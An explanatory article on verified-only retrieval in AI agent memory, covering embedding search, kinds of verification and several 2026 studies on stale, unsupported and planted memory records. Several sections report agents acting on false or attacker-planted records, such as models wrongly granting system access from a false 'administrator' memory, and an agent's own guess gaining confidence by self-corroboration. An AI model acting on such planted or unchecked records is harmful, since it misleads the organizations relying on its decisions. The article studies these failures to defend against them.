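# Verified-only retrieval in the memory of AI agents, and its costs in completeness and freshness

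## How an agent stores facts and retrieves them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, searching files or sending messages, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Many agents work for the same people over weeks or months and need facts from earlier sessions, such as which server to use, who approves a change, or what a customer asked for last time. Agent memory is the system that stores these facts and later gives some of them to the model. Stored facts can be wrong, out of date or planted by an attacker. Verified-only retrieval is a safeguard that gives the model only the stored facts that have passed a stated check. However, it withholds true facts that nobody has checked, and it can keep supplying checked facts after they stop being true.

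### Why the prompt is not enough

A language model can hold a fact in its weights or in its prompt. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and in most agents they stay fixed after deployment, as Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, so they don't include a rule that a team adopts later. The prompt is the text that the model receives with each request, and its contents are lost when the session ends unless software saves them. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes a simple remedy in which the model writes notes to files that outlast the session and reads them back later. The tool's instructions tell the model to expect that its context may be reset at any moment and that it will lose whatever it has not yet written down.

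An agent could save everything and send the model the whole history every time, now that prompts can be long enough to make this a serious option. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's specification page for one of its 2026 models, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Sending everything also tends to give better answers. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer questions from either full conversations or 20 retrieved facts. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with histories of about 100,000 tokens, it answered 82.4% of questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the retrieved facts. A smaller model had condensed each history into about 2,900 tokens of facts, losing detail in the process.

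The case for memory is largely financial. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for any request above 272,000 tokens. Sending a 900,000-token history once therefore costs $18, or $1.80 if the provider can reuse a cached copy, while sending a thousand tokens of retrieved facts costs one cent. For histories of 100,000 tokens, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated that the memory system becomes cheaper after about ten turns, even with a 90% discount on cached text. A history that keeps growing will also eventually exceed any context window.

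### From a conversation to a record

One example is a deployment assistant, an agent that releases new versions of a company's software. In September an engineer tells it, "After last week's outage we want two people to approve every deploy, not one." The message goes into the source log, the unedited history of conversations and tool results. Software then makes a memory record from the log, which is one stored statement with metadata. The statement might read "Two reviewers must approve a deploy."

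An agent's store is the whole collection of its records. The metadata in each record vary from system to system. In *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026), a record has its content, a category, an attribute name (here something like "required reviewers"), a state (active, superseded, retracted or expired), the time it entered the store and, if it describes an event, the time of that event. Other systems add who made the statement and which person or team may use it.

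Systems also differ in how much they rewrite. Some keep the conversation word for word in short chunks. Others have a language model extract self-contained facts, compare each with similar records already in the store, and decide whether to add it, update an old record or do nothing. Still others compress a whole session into a paragraph. Any rewriting can lose information. For example, the record above omits "After last week's outage", so it lacks the reason for the rule, although the source log still has it.

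### From a question to the prompt

In November someone asks the assistant how many reviewers a deploy needs. By then the store may hold thousands of records, but space or budget limits allow only a handful in the prompt.

Most systems choose that handful with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 1,536 of them in the model that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit used, which a neural network computes from a piece of text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes one embedding for each record when it stores the record and another for the question when it arrives. It then ranks the records by how close they lie to the question, so that relevance becomes a matter of geometry, as the survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes it. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the record's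 vector *m*:

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way. The vectors for "Who has to sign off on a release?" and "Two reviewers must approve a deploy" can be close even though the only word the sentences share is "a".

Keyword search matches the words in a question to the words in each record. Its standard formula, BM25, raises a record's score for every word the two share, and raises it more for words that are rare in the store. It works well for error codes and port numbers but badly when the question and the record use different vocabulary. Hybrid search pools the candidates from keyword and embedding search, and some systems then use a language model to rank them.

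However the system ranks records, it keeps only the first *k*, a method called "top-*k* retrieval". The value of *k* is often small. In Memory Bank, Google's commercial memory service, it is 3 unless the developer changes it, according to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*. With that default, a true and useful record ranked fourth has no effect on the answer.

A metadata filter checks a field, such as owner or date, and excludes every record that fails, however similar its text is to the question. Memory Bank applies such a filter before it compares embeddings. It considers only records whose scope, the field for whom or what a record is meant, exactly matches the scope of the request. According to Google Cloud, the scope is fixed when the record is created, and nobody can edit it afterwards. Verified-only retrieval is also a filter, on whichever field holds the result of a check. If the filter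 runs before the records are ranked, all *k* places go to records that pass it. If it runs after the top *k* are chosen, it may leave few records or none, even when eligible ones rank lower.

Finally, the software copies the surviving records into the prompt, next to the question. The reader is the language model that receives this prompt and answers or acts. It receives only those few records from the store.

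### How much the choice of retrieval matters

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, measured memory writing and retrieval separately. Using 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations, each spanning many sessions, they tested every combination of three ways of writing memory and three ways of retrieving it. The writing methods were raw three-turn chunks, extracted facts in the style of the memory product Mem0, and one summary per session in the style of the research system MemGPT. The retrieval methods were cosine similarity, BM25, and a hybrid in which GPT-5.2 reordered the pooled candidates. GPT-5-mini always answered from the top five records, and a language model graded the answers against a reference.

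| Correct answers (%) | Cosine | BM25 | Hybrid with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Average | 73.4 | 57.1 | 77.2 |

Averaged over the writing methods, accuracy differs by 20 points between the worst and best retrieval methods. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of the writing method at 3 to 8 points, but in their results the gap between the best and worst writing methods is 7.8 points under cosine and hybrid retrieval and 13.3 under BM25. Most of the 20-point difference between retrieval methods comes from the weakness of BM25 in this set-up. Cosine and the much more expensive hybrid differ by under 4 points on average, which is less than the gap between writing methods.

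The breakdown of errors is better evidence that search is the weak stage. Depending on the combination, between 11% and 46% of all questions failed because the five records did not contain enough to answer them. Only 4% to 8% failed even though a relevant record was among the five. The first range overstates search failures, because it includes questions whose answer the writing step had already discarded. Human annotators who checked 200 of the errors also attributed more of them to the reader than the automatic judge had (39 versus 31). Neither qualification changes the general picture, and *MEMTIER* (2026) reports a similar one for a small reader of 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 35% to 55% when the researchers put the right sessions into the prompt.

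The ranking of the methods is less certain. Fu and colleagues ran a similar comparison in November 2026 with a newer reader, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 100 LoCoMo questions. BM25 reached 64% and embedding search 52%, the reverse of the earlier order, while the full conversation gave 89%. (LoCoMo conversations average only about 16,000 tokens, so they fit easily into a modern prompt.) The way a system writes facts to memory can also matter. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed one component at a time in several existing systems. In one of them, storing summaries instead of the user's original words cut the overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers from 38.9 to 15.6 on a 100-point scale. In another, the "fine" extraction mode scored 5.0, while the "fast" mode scored 40.8.

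The experiments all indicate that a model can do little without the right record, and that ordinary search often fails to retrieve it. They don't establish that one search method is best or that how facts are written to memory hardly matters. A verified-only rule removes further candidate records during retrieval.

### A store of six records

An invented example, the deployment assistant's store in November, illustrates the trade-offs. Here, "verified" means that an engineer has compared the statement with the live settings of the deployment system. Other kinds of checks establish different things.

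| No. | Memory record | What the metadata show | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One reviewer must approve a deploy | Verified in March | Right until September |
| 2 | Two reviewers must approve a deploy | An engineer's statement from September, not yet verified | Right now |
| 3 | Our service listens on port 8443 | Verified | Right |
| 4 | The maintenance window is Sunday, 02:00 to 04:00 | Unverified | Right |
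| 5 | The billing service listens on port 9090 | Owner: the billing team | Right, for that team's service |
| 6 | The last release failed because the disk was full | The agent's own guess, unverified | Wrong |

The assistant has only the first three columns to work with. Its users put four questions to it:

- How many reviewers does a deploy need now?
- When is the maintenance window?
- Which port does our service use?
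- How has the reviewer rule changed?

The first question needs record 2, the second needs record 4, the third needs record 3, and the last question needs records 1 and 2. None needs record 5 or 6, but search may well return these anyway, because record 5 has nearly the same wording as record 3.

### Four results of a lookup

A lookup for the reviewer question can end in four ways. A current answer gives the right fact with the value that holds at the time in question, which here is two reviewers. A stale answer gives the right fact with an outdated value, here one reviewer. A miss returns a different fact, such as a port, or nothing useful. In an abstention, the system declines to answer or act because its evidence is not good enough, and it may ask the engineer.

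*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), a benchmark of facts that change over time, defines the first three for the top-ranked record. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts the reader's final answers into latest, stale, unknown and other. Search results and final answers are worth separating because the reader can give the old value even when the search ranks the current record first.

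Whether an answer is stale depends on the question as well as the record. Someone who asks how a rule has changed wants both the old value and the new one, so Mullick and Tüzün allow both for questions about change. Similarly, under the marking instructions in *PACMI* (2026), a paper on invalidating outdated memories, an old record counts against an answer that presents it as current, but not against one that uses it as evidence about the past.

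A single accuracy score does not distinguish between missing a fact and finding an old version of it. In Murshed's results for plain embedding search, a current record ranked first on 46.4% of 468 questions, such as which team an athlete plays for now. On another 53.0%, the search found the right fact in an old version, and it missed the fact on only 0.6%. The old and new statements both name the athlete, and the question names neither team, so the two versions score about equally. The same is true of the reviewer records, which differ in little more than "one" and "two". A search that is better at finding the right subject would fix the misses but would not help rank current versions above old ones.

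The score can also suggest that the wrong component failed. In one of Poikarayil and colleagues' tests, keyword search retrieved the newest statement for all 100 questions, yet the reader, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, answered only 45 correctly. Much of the trouble came from contamination, where the retrieved records included both a current and a stale version of the same fact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that the accuracy of final answers does not show whether the memory items behind them were relevant or trustworthy.

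Two assistants can be equally accurate but fail with different consequences. Suppose each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 30, one gives an outdated value, while the other says that it cannot confirm the answer and asks a person. The first will eventually release code that only one person has approved when the team requires two approvals. The second takes up a few minutes of someone's time whenever it asks.

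## What makes a memory record verified

In the deployment assistant's store, a record is "verified" when an engineer has compared it with the live settings. Other systems call a record verified when a language model has approved it, when it came from a trusted person, or when the agent has noted it more than once. A verified-only rule excludes different records depending on which of these criteria the filter uses.

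### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known origin | Who or what the statement came from, and when | Whether the source was right |
| Support in the source log | A passage in the log backs the statement | Whether the passage was right |
| Confirmation by a tool or test | A query or test gave a matching result at a certain time | Whether the result still holds |
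| Approval by a person | Someone with authority accepted the statement | What that person looked at first |
| Agreement among observations | Several observations state the same thing | Whether they share a source |

A record's provenance is its recorded origin. Wang and colleagues want it to cover more than a name and a date, including how long the statement holds, which records conflict with it and which later answers relied on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that provenance also helps against people who deliberately plant false records, provided they cannot forge it.

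Support in the source log is a stricter test, because the log has to support what the record states. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which someone tells an agent, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the memory system stores that Alice became an administrator on August 3, 2026. The log contains only a rumor of a promotion, so it doesn't support the record. Kwon's software compares each new record with its source and looks for lost hedges, attributions, conditions and dates. If it finds no matching passage, it marks the record as uncheckable and doesn't pass it. A checker that reads only the passages attached to a record can also discard a supported record if some of the evidence is elsewhere in the log. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) sets out to measure this loss.

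Two checkers can disagree widely about whether a claim is supported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI search feature Reddit Answers, ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a model built for fact-checking, marked 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, while a general language model used as a judge marked 11.0%. Only 8.7% were marked unsupported by both. The claims were summaries of forum comments, not memory records, but with the same disagreement, 71% or 89% of a memory store could count as verified, depending on the checker.

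Records can also be unverified for different reasons. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project in which a language model writes an encyclopedia from what it learned in training, has its checker label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and allows "refuted" only when the evidence contradicts the claim. A memory store needs a fourth value for records that nobody has checked. With a single yes-or-no field, an engineer's unchecked statement looks the same as one that a check has disproved.

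### Verified, but not true, current, relevant or permitted

Record 6 in the example store, the agent's guess about a full disk, has a known origin but is wrong. If the agent wrote the guess into its notes as a conclusion, the source log also supports it. The live settings and an engineer's approval both supported Record 1 in March, but it has been out of date since September. Record 3 passed the same check and is still right, but it doesn't help answer the reviewer question. Record 5 has a known owner and is right about the billing service, but the assistant may not use it to answer a question about its own team's port.

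Record 4 is the opposite case. It is true, current, relevant to the maintenance question and accessible to the assistant, but a verified-only rule excludes it.

Some designs use "verified" in yet another sense, to mean consistent with what the store already holds. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose that a store protect a set of core facts and reject any addition that contradicts them. If Δ*M* is the proposed addition and *M*core the protected set, the store rejects Δ*M* whenever

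Δ*M* ∧ *M*core ⊨ ⊥

which means that the two together imply a contradiction. Suppose record 1 had been a core fact in September. The store would have rejected record 2, and the assistant would have gone on asking for one reviewer. Lam and colleagues, who have not tested the proposal, acknowledge that it may reject real changes such as a user's new address.

### Atlas: three checks before a fact reaches the prompt

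*Compiled Memory* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes Atlas, which applies a verified-only rule to an agent's instructions. The agent first works through training examples with known correct answers. A language model then turns the agent's errors into rules, and its successes on hard cases into notes that protect those rules from later edits. In one example, the agent had to find the governing law in a contract and copied a clause about the courts of Manhattan along with the law of New York. The resulting rule was to give only the jurisdiction and stop before any wording about courts.

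Each candidate fact then goes through three checks:

1. **Duplicate test.** Atlas rejects the candidate if its embedding has a similarity above 0.92 to that of a stored fact.
2. **Model verdict.** A language model reviews candidates in batches of ten and chooses to accept, reject, merge or send each to review. If the model call fails, the candidate goes to review.
3. **Keyword grounding.** The candidate must share at least two significant words with the episode it came from.

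A fact that passes starts with a confidence *c* of 0.5. A later candidate that corroborates it raises *c* to 1 − 0.3(1 − *c*), and one that contradicts it lowers *c* to 0.7*c*. One corroboration therefore raises a new fact's confidence to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, the cut-off for reaching the prompt. A language model then writes the selected facts into the agent's standing instructions.

The keyword check is weak. A log entry that reads "The release failed, but the disk was not full" shares four significant words with record 6 but contradicts it. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that shared keywords do not amount to entailment. Verification depends mostly on the model's verdict and on the known answers in the training examples, and a deployed assistant seldom has such answers.

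With the rewritten instructions, GPT-4o's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for finding clauses in contracts rose from 61.9 to 70.5 on a 100-point scale. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, a similar score rose from 48.6 to 51.8. These scores measure the agent's performance, not how many of the accepted facts were true or how many true facts Atlas rejected. The new instructions were also longer, at about 1,570 tokens compared with 960. Rhodes and Kang report that four facts raised the contract score by 6.7 points, while a noisier set of 20 raised it by only 1.0. They take this as evidence for quality control, but the version with four facts also lacked a duplicate test, and each version ran only once.

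### Veracium: a rule about who said it

*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) presents Veracium, an open-source memory library that never asserts a fact supported only by third-party text, such as an email the user received. Such a fact either stays out of the prompt or appears in a separate block of unverified claims. Content that mixes sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one. Veracium checks where a fact came from, not whether it is true, so it can accept a user's own mistake but will not accept a relative's correct email about a changed venue.

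Spencer's evaluation compares whole memory systems over time. A program generated fictional users and facts about their lives, with start and end dates. A language model then wrote chats and emails based on those facts, so the correct answer at any date was known in advance. Six of the users had nine weeks of history, and each system answered 108 questions about them three times at each of three dates. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers and Claude Sonnet 5 graded them.

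| Correct answers (%) | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a size limit | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Embedding search | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| Graph that records who made each claim | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Layered design used in Veracium | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |
| No memory | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

The summary scores five points higher than the graph at week 3 but twelve points lower at week 9. It stays within its size limit by deleting old material, and its accuracy on questions about the earliest weeks fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. A stricter grader, DeepSeek v3.2, found the same reversal for all six users. However, it scored the whole history slightly above the layered design at week 9, where the layered design had previously led.

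The summary was missing records because of a size limit, not because they failed a check. Still, the reversal suggests that tests of a verified-only rule may miss the harm from withheld records if they cover only a few weeks of history.

The comparison does not test Veracium's rule itself, which Spencer leaves to future work. The choice of questions would also favor the rule in such a test. To confirm that 220 generated questions were answerable, Spencer gave a model the complete history, then removed five questions that the model declined because the only evidence was third-party text. Veracium would withhold a correct answer to questions of this kind.

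### Ranking tool-verified facts above hearsay

A store can also use verification to rank records without excluding any. In *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026), a graph memory for agents, the software multiplies each fact's confidence score by a number that depends on the best evidence attached. A supervisor's approval gives 1.0, a matching tool result 0.9, support from another stored fact 0.7, and a claim without evidence 0.5. A fact for which nobody has registered a claim gets 0.8. Registering a claim therefore lowers a fact's rank until evidence arrives, which discourages anyone who wants the agent to use the fact from registering one.

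Confidence has a modest effect on the ranking. It is one of eleven components of the total score, and in the settings for coding agents its weight is 0.3, compared with 1.5 for relevance to the current message. Going from no evidence to a supervisor's approval adds at most 0.15 to the score, as much as a rise of 0.1 in cosine similarity. A separate component for the amount of evidence can add up to 0.2 more. Hearsay worded much like the current message can still outrank a verified fact that is slightly off topic.

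Lupascu and Lupascu ran more than 2,200 software tests, some of which confirm that a better-verified fact outranks an otherwise equal one. They did not measure whether the agent's answers improved.

### Why repeated observations can mislead

Agreement is good evidence only if the observations are independent. Suppose that each of three observers is wrong 20% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them copy the third, that chance is 20%, the same as for a single observer.

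An agent's sessions often copy one another in this sense. The deployment assistant guesses that a full disk caused the failed release and saves the guess as record 6. In the next session it retrieves record 6 and repeats the explanation in its notes, where the software finds what looks like a second observation. If Atlas accepted that as corroboration, the guess's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.85 and Atlas would include the guess in the prompt.

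Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, use the term "false promotion" for saving a candidate record that should have stayed out. Their procedure, GovMem, has four steps:

1. Group similar observations into one candidate, and keep the source, prompt and triggering event of each.
2. Count support by group, so that observations with a shared prompt, tool or earlier event do not count as separate votes.
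3. Look for evidence against the candidate, and check that it applies to the intended project or setting.
4. Promote the candidate, reject it or send it to a person.

On synthetic data, 59.7% of the candidates promoted by counting repetitions were bad, as were 62.5% of those promoted by counting distinct sources. GovMem reduced the share to 4.0% and still promoted 96% of the valid candidates, but it sent 15.1% of all candidates to a person. The synthetic cases contain the signals that GovMem is designed to detect, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would help.

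Qi and colleagues also labeled 120 candidates from their own project's records and judged 67 of them safe to save. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Rule | Promoted | Wrongly promoted | Safe ones promoted (of 67) | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 120 | 53 | 67 | 0 |
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 66 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 65 | 45 |
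| Review everything not independent | 61 | 2 | 59 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 30 | 83 |

GovMem makes few mistakes here largely because it promotes little and leaves 83 decisions to people. A simple rule of sending every candidate that lacks independent support to review is almost as safe, promotes nearly twice as many good records and needs fewer reviews. On the 35 candidates set aside for testing, GovMem's false promotion rate was 11.1%, with a confidence interval from zero to 37.5%.

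Results from outside the project were much worse. Two reviewers examined 133 candidates from the traces of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and found none that was safe to save automatically. Eleven had passed a verification step, but much of what counted as verification was standard test output, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. Qi and colleagues had picked the 133 as high-impact or borderline cases, so the result does not estimate a typical error rate. They also counted a record as safe only if it was useful in later tasks, so some of the rejected candidates may have been true.

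### The argument for verified-only retrieval

Lam and colleagues make the general case for checks both before storage and before reading. An error in an ordinary document search affects one answer, but an agent that rewrites its own memory can carry an error into later records. To get from there to a rule that shows the reader nothing but verified records takes five premises:

1. **Readers treat retrieved text as fact.** If they weighed each record by its status, the store could send everything with a label.
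2. **Unverified records are false more often than verified ones.**
3. **The check separates true from false well enough.** This can't be taken for granted, since the two language models that Kwon tried as judges missed 10 and 14 of 20 bad records.
4. **A missing fact costs less than a false one.** That is plausible for the number of people who must approve a deploy, but much less so for an allergy that a patient has mentioned and nobody has confirmed.
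5. **A passed check stays valid.** Record 1 is a counterexample, and *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes how an agent can go wrong with accurate records once the reasons behind an earlier verdict fail.

There is direct evidence on how readers treat retrieved text, and some on how often unverified records are false.

### Do readers treat retrieved text as fact?

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) had five models decide requests for access to a company's systems. Their memory contained a false record that an employee, Alice, was an administrator, but she had only viewer rights. All five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Attributing the record to "a user" made a real difference only to Claude Haiku 4.5, which then granted 47%.

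The wording of the claim mattered far more. When the memory said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models granted nothing and the others granted between 24% and 40%. When it described her status as recorded but never verified, no model granted more than 1%. Putting a note beside a confident statement was less reliable. In a similar test, an "unverified" note cut wrong decisions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 18% but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. Spencer likewise found that a reader still asserted a claim flagged "unconfirmed".

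Such notes can also hurt performance when the record is right. With a correct record of Alice's rights, the "unverified" note led the models to refer between 0% and 74% of requests to a person needlessly. An explicit instruction not to trust the record led all of them to refer every request. When Kwon added a second source, a staff directory that was always right, the three models tested with it decided every case correctly.

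Kwon gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, ordinary conversations in which someone mentions early on that Alice is an administrator. When the conversation also mentioned that she had since lost those rights, both products updated the record and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the old fact without qualification, and the model wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. A verified-only rule would have prevented these errors only if it checked Alice's current rights, because the record would have passed a check against the source log.

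So the premise holds for confidently worded records, at least in scenarios where memory is the only basis for a decision. It is weaker for tentative wording and for stronger models. GPT-5.4 discounted records with nearly any hedge, including "reportedly", which most of the older models took as fact. Instead of excluding a doubtful record, a store can therefore keep the original doubt in its wording. When Kwon instructed the model that writes the records to do this, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on well-founded statements without hesitation.

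### Are unverified records false more often?

Among the candidate memories that Qi and colleagues sorted by type of support, 7 of the 46 with independent support were unsafe to save (15%), compared with 31 of the 37 with copied, shared, untrusted or unknown support (84%). Part of this gap comes from the labeling instructions, which allowed a candidate to count as safe only if its support was independent or someone had explicitly verified it.

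Labels that don't depend on the check give a less tidy picture. Kwon had a language model extract records from business emails and then judged 94 of them without seeing the software's verdicts. Of these, 29 were bad, and 27 of the 29 contained something wrong, invented or inferred. One record stated that Lynn works with Steve in logistics, but the email had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. Extraction can clearly create false records from a sound log. Yet the word-based checks hardly singled them out, since 34% of the records they flagged were bad, against 31% of all those judged. (The sample contained extra flagged records, so neither figure is a general error rate, and Kwon, the only judge, repeated the same label on just 70% of the items in a second pass.)

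Checking records against the facts themselves works better. Spencer compared stored records with the scripts behind the invented users and found that 24.2% of answers were wrong when the fact they depended on was missing or distorted in memory, compared with 1.6% when it was intact. The same model audited the records and graded the answers, which may exaggerate the difference. This check also needs a script to compare against, and real users don't have one.

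Many records are unverified only because no evidence is available. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the model-written encyclopedia, checked 20,092 claims against Wikipedia and other web pages. As the articles moved further from the starting subject, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share contradicted by the evidence stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. Some of those may well be false, but their growing share reflects how little the web covers obscure subjects and is not evidence of a rising error rate.

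The deployment assistant's store has the same mixture. Record 2 is unverified because the rule is new, record 4 because nobody got around to checking it, and record 6 because it was a guess. Of these three, only record 6 is wrong, but so is one of the two records marked as verified.

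## What is lost when only verified records can be retrieved

Under a verified-only rule, the deployment assistant can answer only one of its users' four questions, the one about the port. Each of the other three needs record 2 or record 4, and nobody has checked either record. Coverage, the share of questions for which retrieval can supply every needed record, falls from 100% to 25%, even though two of the four needed records pass the filter.

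Checking every new record automatically would avoid losing records just because nobody got around to verifying them. The argument for verified-only retrieval would then depend on two of its premises, that the check separates true records from false ones well enough and that a missing fact does less harm than a false one.

### An audit of 400 records

*Memory Is a Derivation* presents DerivAudit, a method for measuring how often a check against the source log goes wrong. The researchers took 400 unedited records produced by two memory-writing programs, half from LoCoMo conversations and half from HaluMem-Medium, a benchmark for errors in agent memory. Each record cites the passages the program gave as its source. The researchers labeled every record twice, once using only the cited passages and once with up to 12 more that a keyword search found earlier in the conversation.

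A record counted as supported only if the passages backed every claim in it and every link between the claims. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, the job, and the job being the reason for the move. Two runs of a language model labeled each record, and a further blinded run settled their disagreements. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 96% of a sample.

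The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo records and 51.0% of the HaluMem records. A search of the wider history found the missing support for 112 of these 187 records, or about 60%. After that search, 391 records had a settled label, 313 supported and 78 unsupported or contradicted. A store that checks records only against their own citations would therefore reject 112 of the 313 sound records, or 36%, even if its checker never made a mistake.

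An "unsupported" record can still be true. One of the 78 records states that Sharon Brown is actively building a sports academy, but the conversation established only that she aspired to set one up. She may have started since, though the log contains no evidence of it.

The researchers then had three open models (Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B) check the 391 records. Each model did this with the citations alone, with the wider history, and with the wider history plus an itemized list of the claims and links to verify. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages and the counts of 313 and 78.

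| Checker and evidence | Supported records kept (%) | Unsupported records admitted (%) | Unsupported share of the store afterwards (%) | Supported records lost per unsupported one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, citations only | 90.4 | 84.6 | 18.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen, wider history | 90.1 | 80.8 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen, wider history, itemized | 90.7 | 76.9 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemma, citations only | 83.7 | 66.7 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
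| Gemma, wider history | 97.1 | 76.9 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma, wider history, itemized | 93.9 | 59.0 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Llama, citations only | 94.6 | 83.3 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama, wider history | 97.4 | 89.7 | 18.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama, wider history, itemized | 97.4 | 88.5 | 18.4 | 0.9 |

Before any check, 78 of 391 records (19.9%) were unsupported. When Qwen checked the records with citations only, it admitted 66 of the unsupported records and 283 supported ones, which lowered the unsupported share of the store to 18.9% (66 of 349). The check rejected 12 unsupported records and 30 supported ones. Rejecting 42 records at random would have removed about eight unsupported ones.

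Gemma, when given the wider history and an itemized list, produces the store with the smallest share of unsupported records. It admits 294 supported records and 46 unsupported ones. This cuts the unsupported share by about a third, but 13.5% of the "verified" records still lack support.

For these models, the check does not separate good records from bad ones well enough to justify trusting whatever passes. With only 78 unsupported records, small differences between the rows mean little. Qwen's drop from 84.6% to 76.9% is a net change of six records and is not statistically significant. Qwen also needed a cut-off tuned on other conversations, without which it admitted between 96% and 99% of the unsupported records. All three models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and stronger checkers may do better. A query to a live system, like the one behind the "verified" mark in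 the deployment assistant's store, avoids the difficulty of interpreting a conversation, but it works only for facts that some system holds.

### Why sound records fail a check

Many records combine several passages. Suppose the deployment assistant's store also contained the statement "The two-reviewer rule followed the outage of September 9." One message in the log says that the team wants two reviewers after last week's outage, and a status entry gives the date of the outage. Neither is enough alone. Some checkers score the record *m* against each passage *e* separately and accept it only if the best score reaches a threshold τ:

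max over *k* of *V*(*m*, *e*ₖ) ≥ τ

This rule rejects a record when every passage scores below τ by itself, even if the passages are conclusive together. The problem is common. Even among the 201 records whose citations were sufficient, 39 needed more than one passage.

Showing the checker all the passages at once removes that obstacle, but the checker can then accept a record that combines details from the log incorrectly. One LoCoMo record states that Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. In the conversation, he is learning the violin and has been playing the piano again for four months. Even the judgment based only on the cited passages marked this record as supported.

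The researchers tested this kind of error with 70 sets of matched examples in which they knew whether the combination was valid. When the pieces lay in different parts of the history, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid combinations, or 11.4% with an itemized list. When the researchers replaced the plausible pieces with irrelevant passages of the same length, acceptance of the invalid records fell from between 65% and 88%, depending on the method, to 10% or less, so the length of the text did not cause the errors. This may help explain why Gemma and Llama admitted more unsupported records when given the wider history, since a longer extract contains more plausible pieces.

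Breaking a record into small claims doesn't solve the problem either. A checker that confirms "Tim is learning the violin" and "four months" separately never checks the link between them. On a set of 512 constructed cases, Qwen caught 60.8% of unsupported links when it judged records as a whole and 16.5% when it judged single claims. Turning the record into questions about who did what to whom led Gemma to catch 97.5% of the unsupported links but keep only 20.5% of the valid records that needed several passages.

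Checking more details can also make a model reject supported records. In another experiment, the researchers left each supported record unchanged but asked the checker to confirm two or four additional statements that they had already established as true. Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% with no additions to 12.1% with two and 2.6% with four. Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% with four. Qwen still admitted 98.1%, although its confidence declined for nearly every record.

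One reason is that the checker must accept every statement in a record, so each added detail is another chance for the record to be rejected. That can't fully explain the losses, because a model that accepts 93% of records should not reject nearly all of them when two more true statements are added. The added statements came from other records of the same conversation, but the checker was shown the same evidence as before, which may not have covered them. Either way, a team that makes its check more thorough could end up with a store that has far fewer records and is no more accurate.

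Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, found a similar loss with a different check. Their software prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the available context supports a new fact, and stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. They tested it on 50 facts from LoCoMo and a false version of each, made by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. With Qwen2.5-32B as the checker, the rates they report correspond to storing 29 of the 50 true facts and 15 of the 50 false ones. With three other models, the software stored between 52% and 68% of the true facts.

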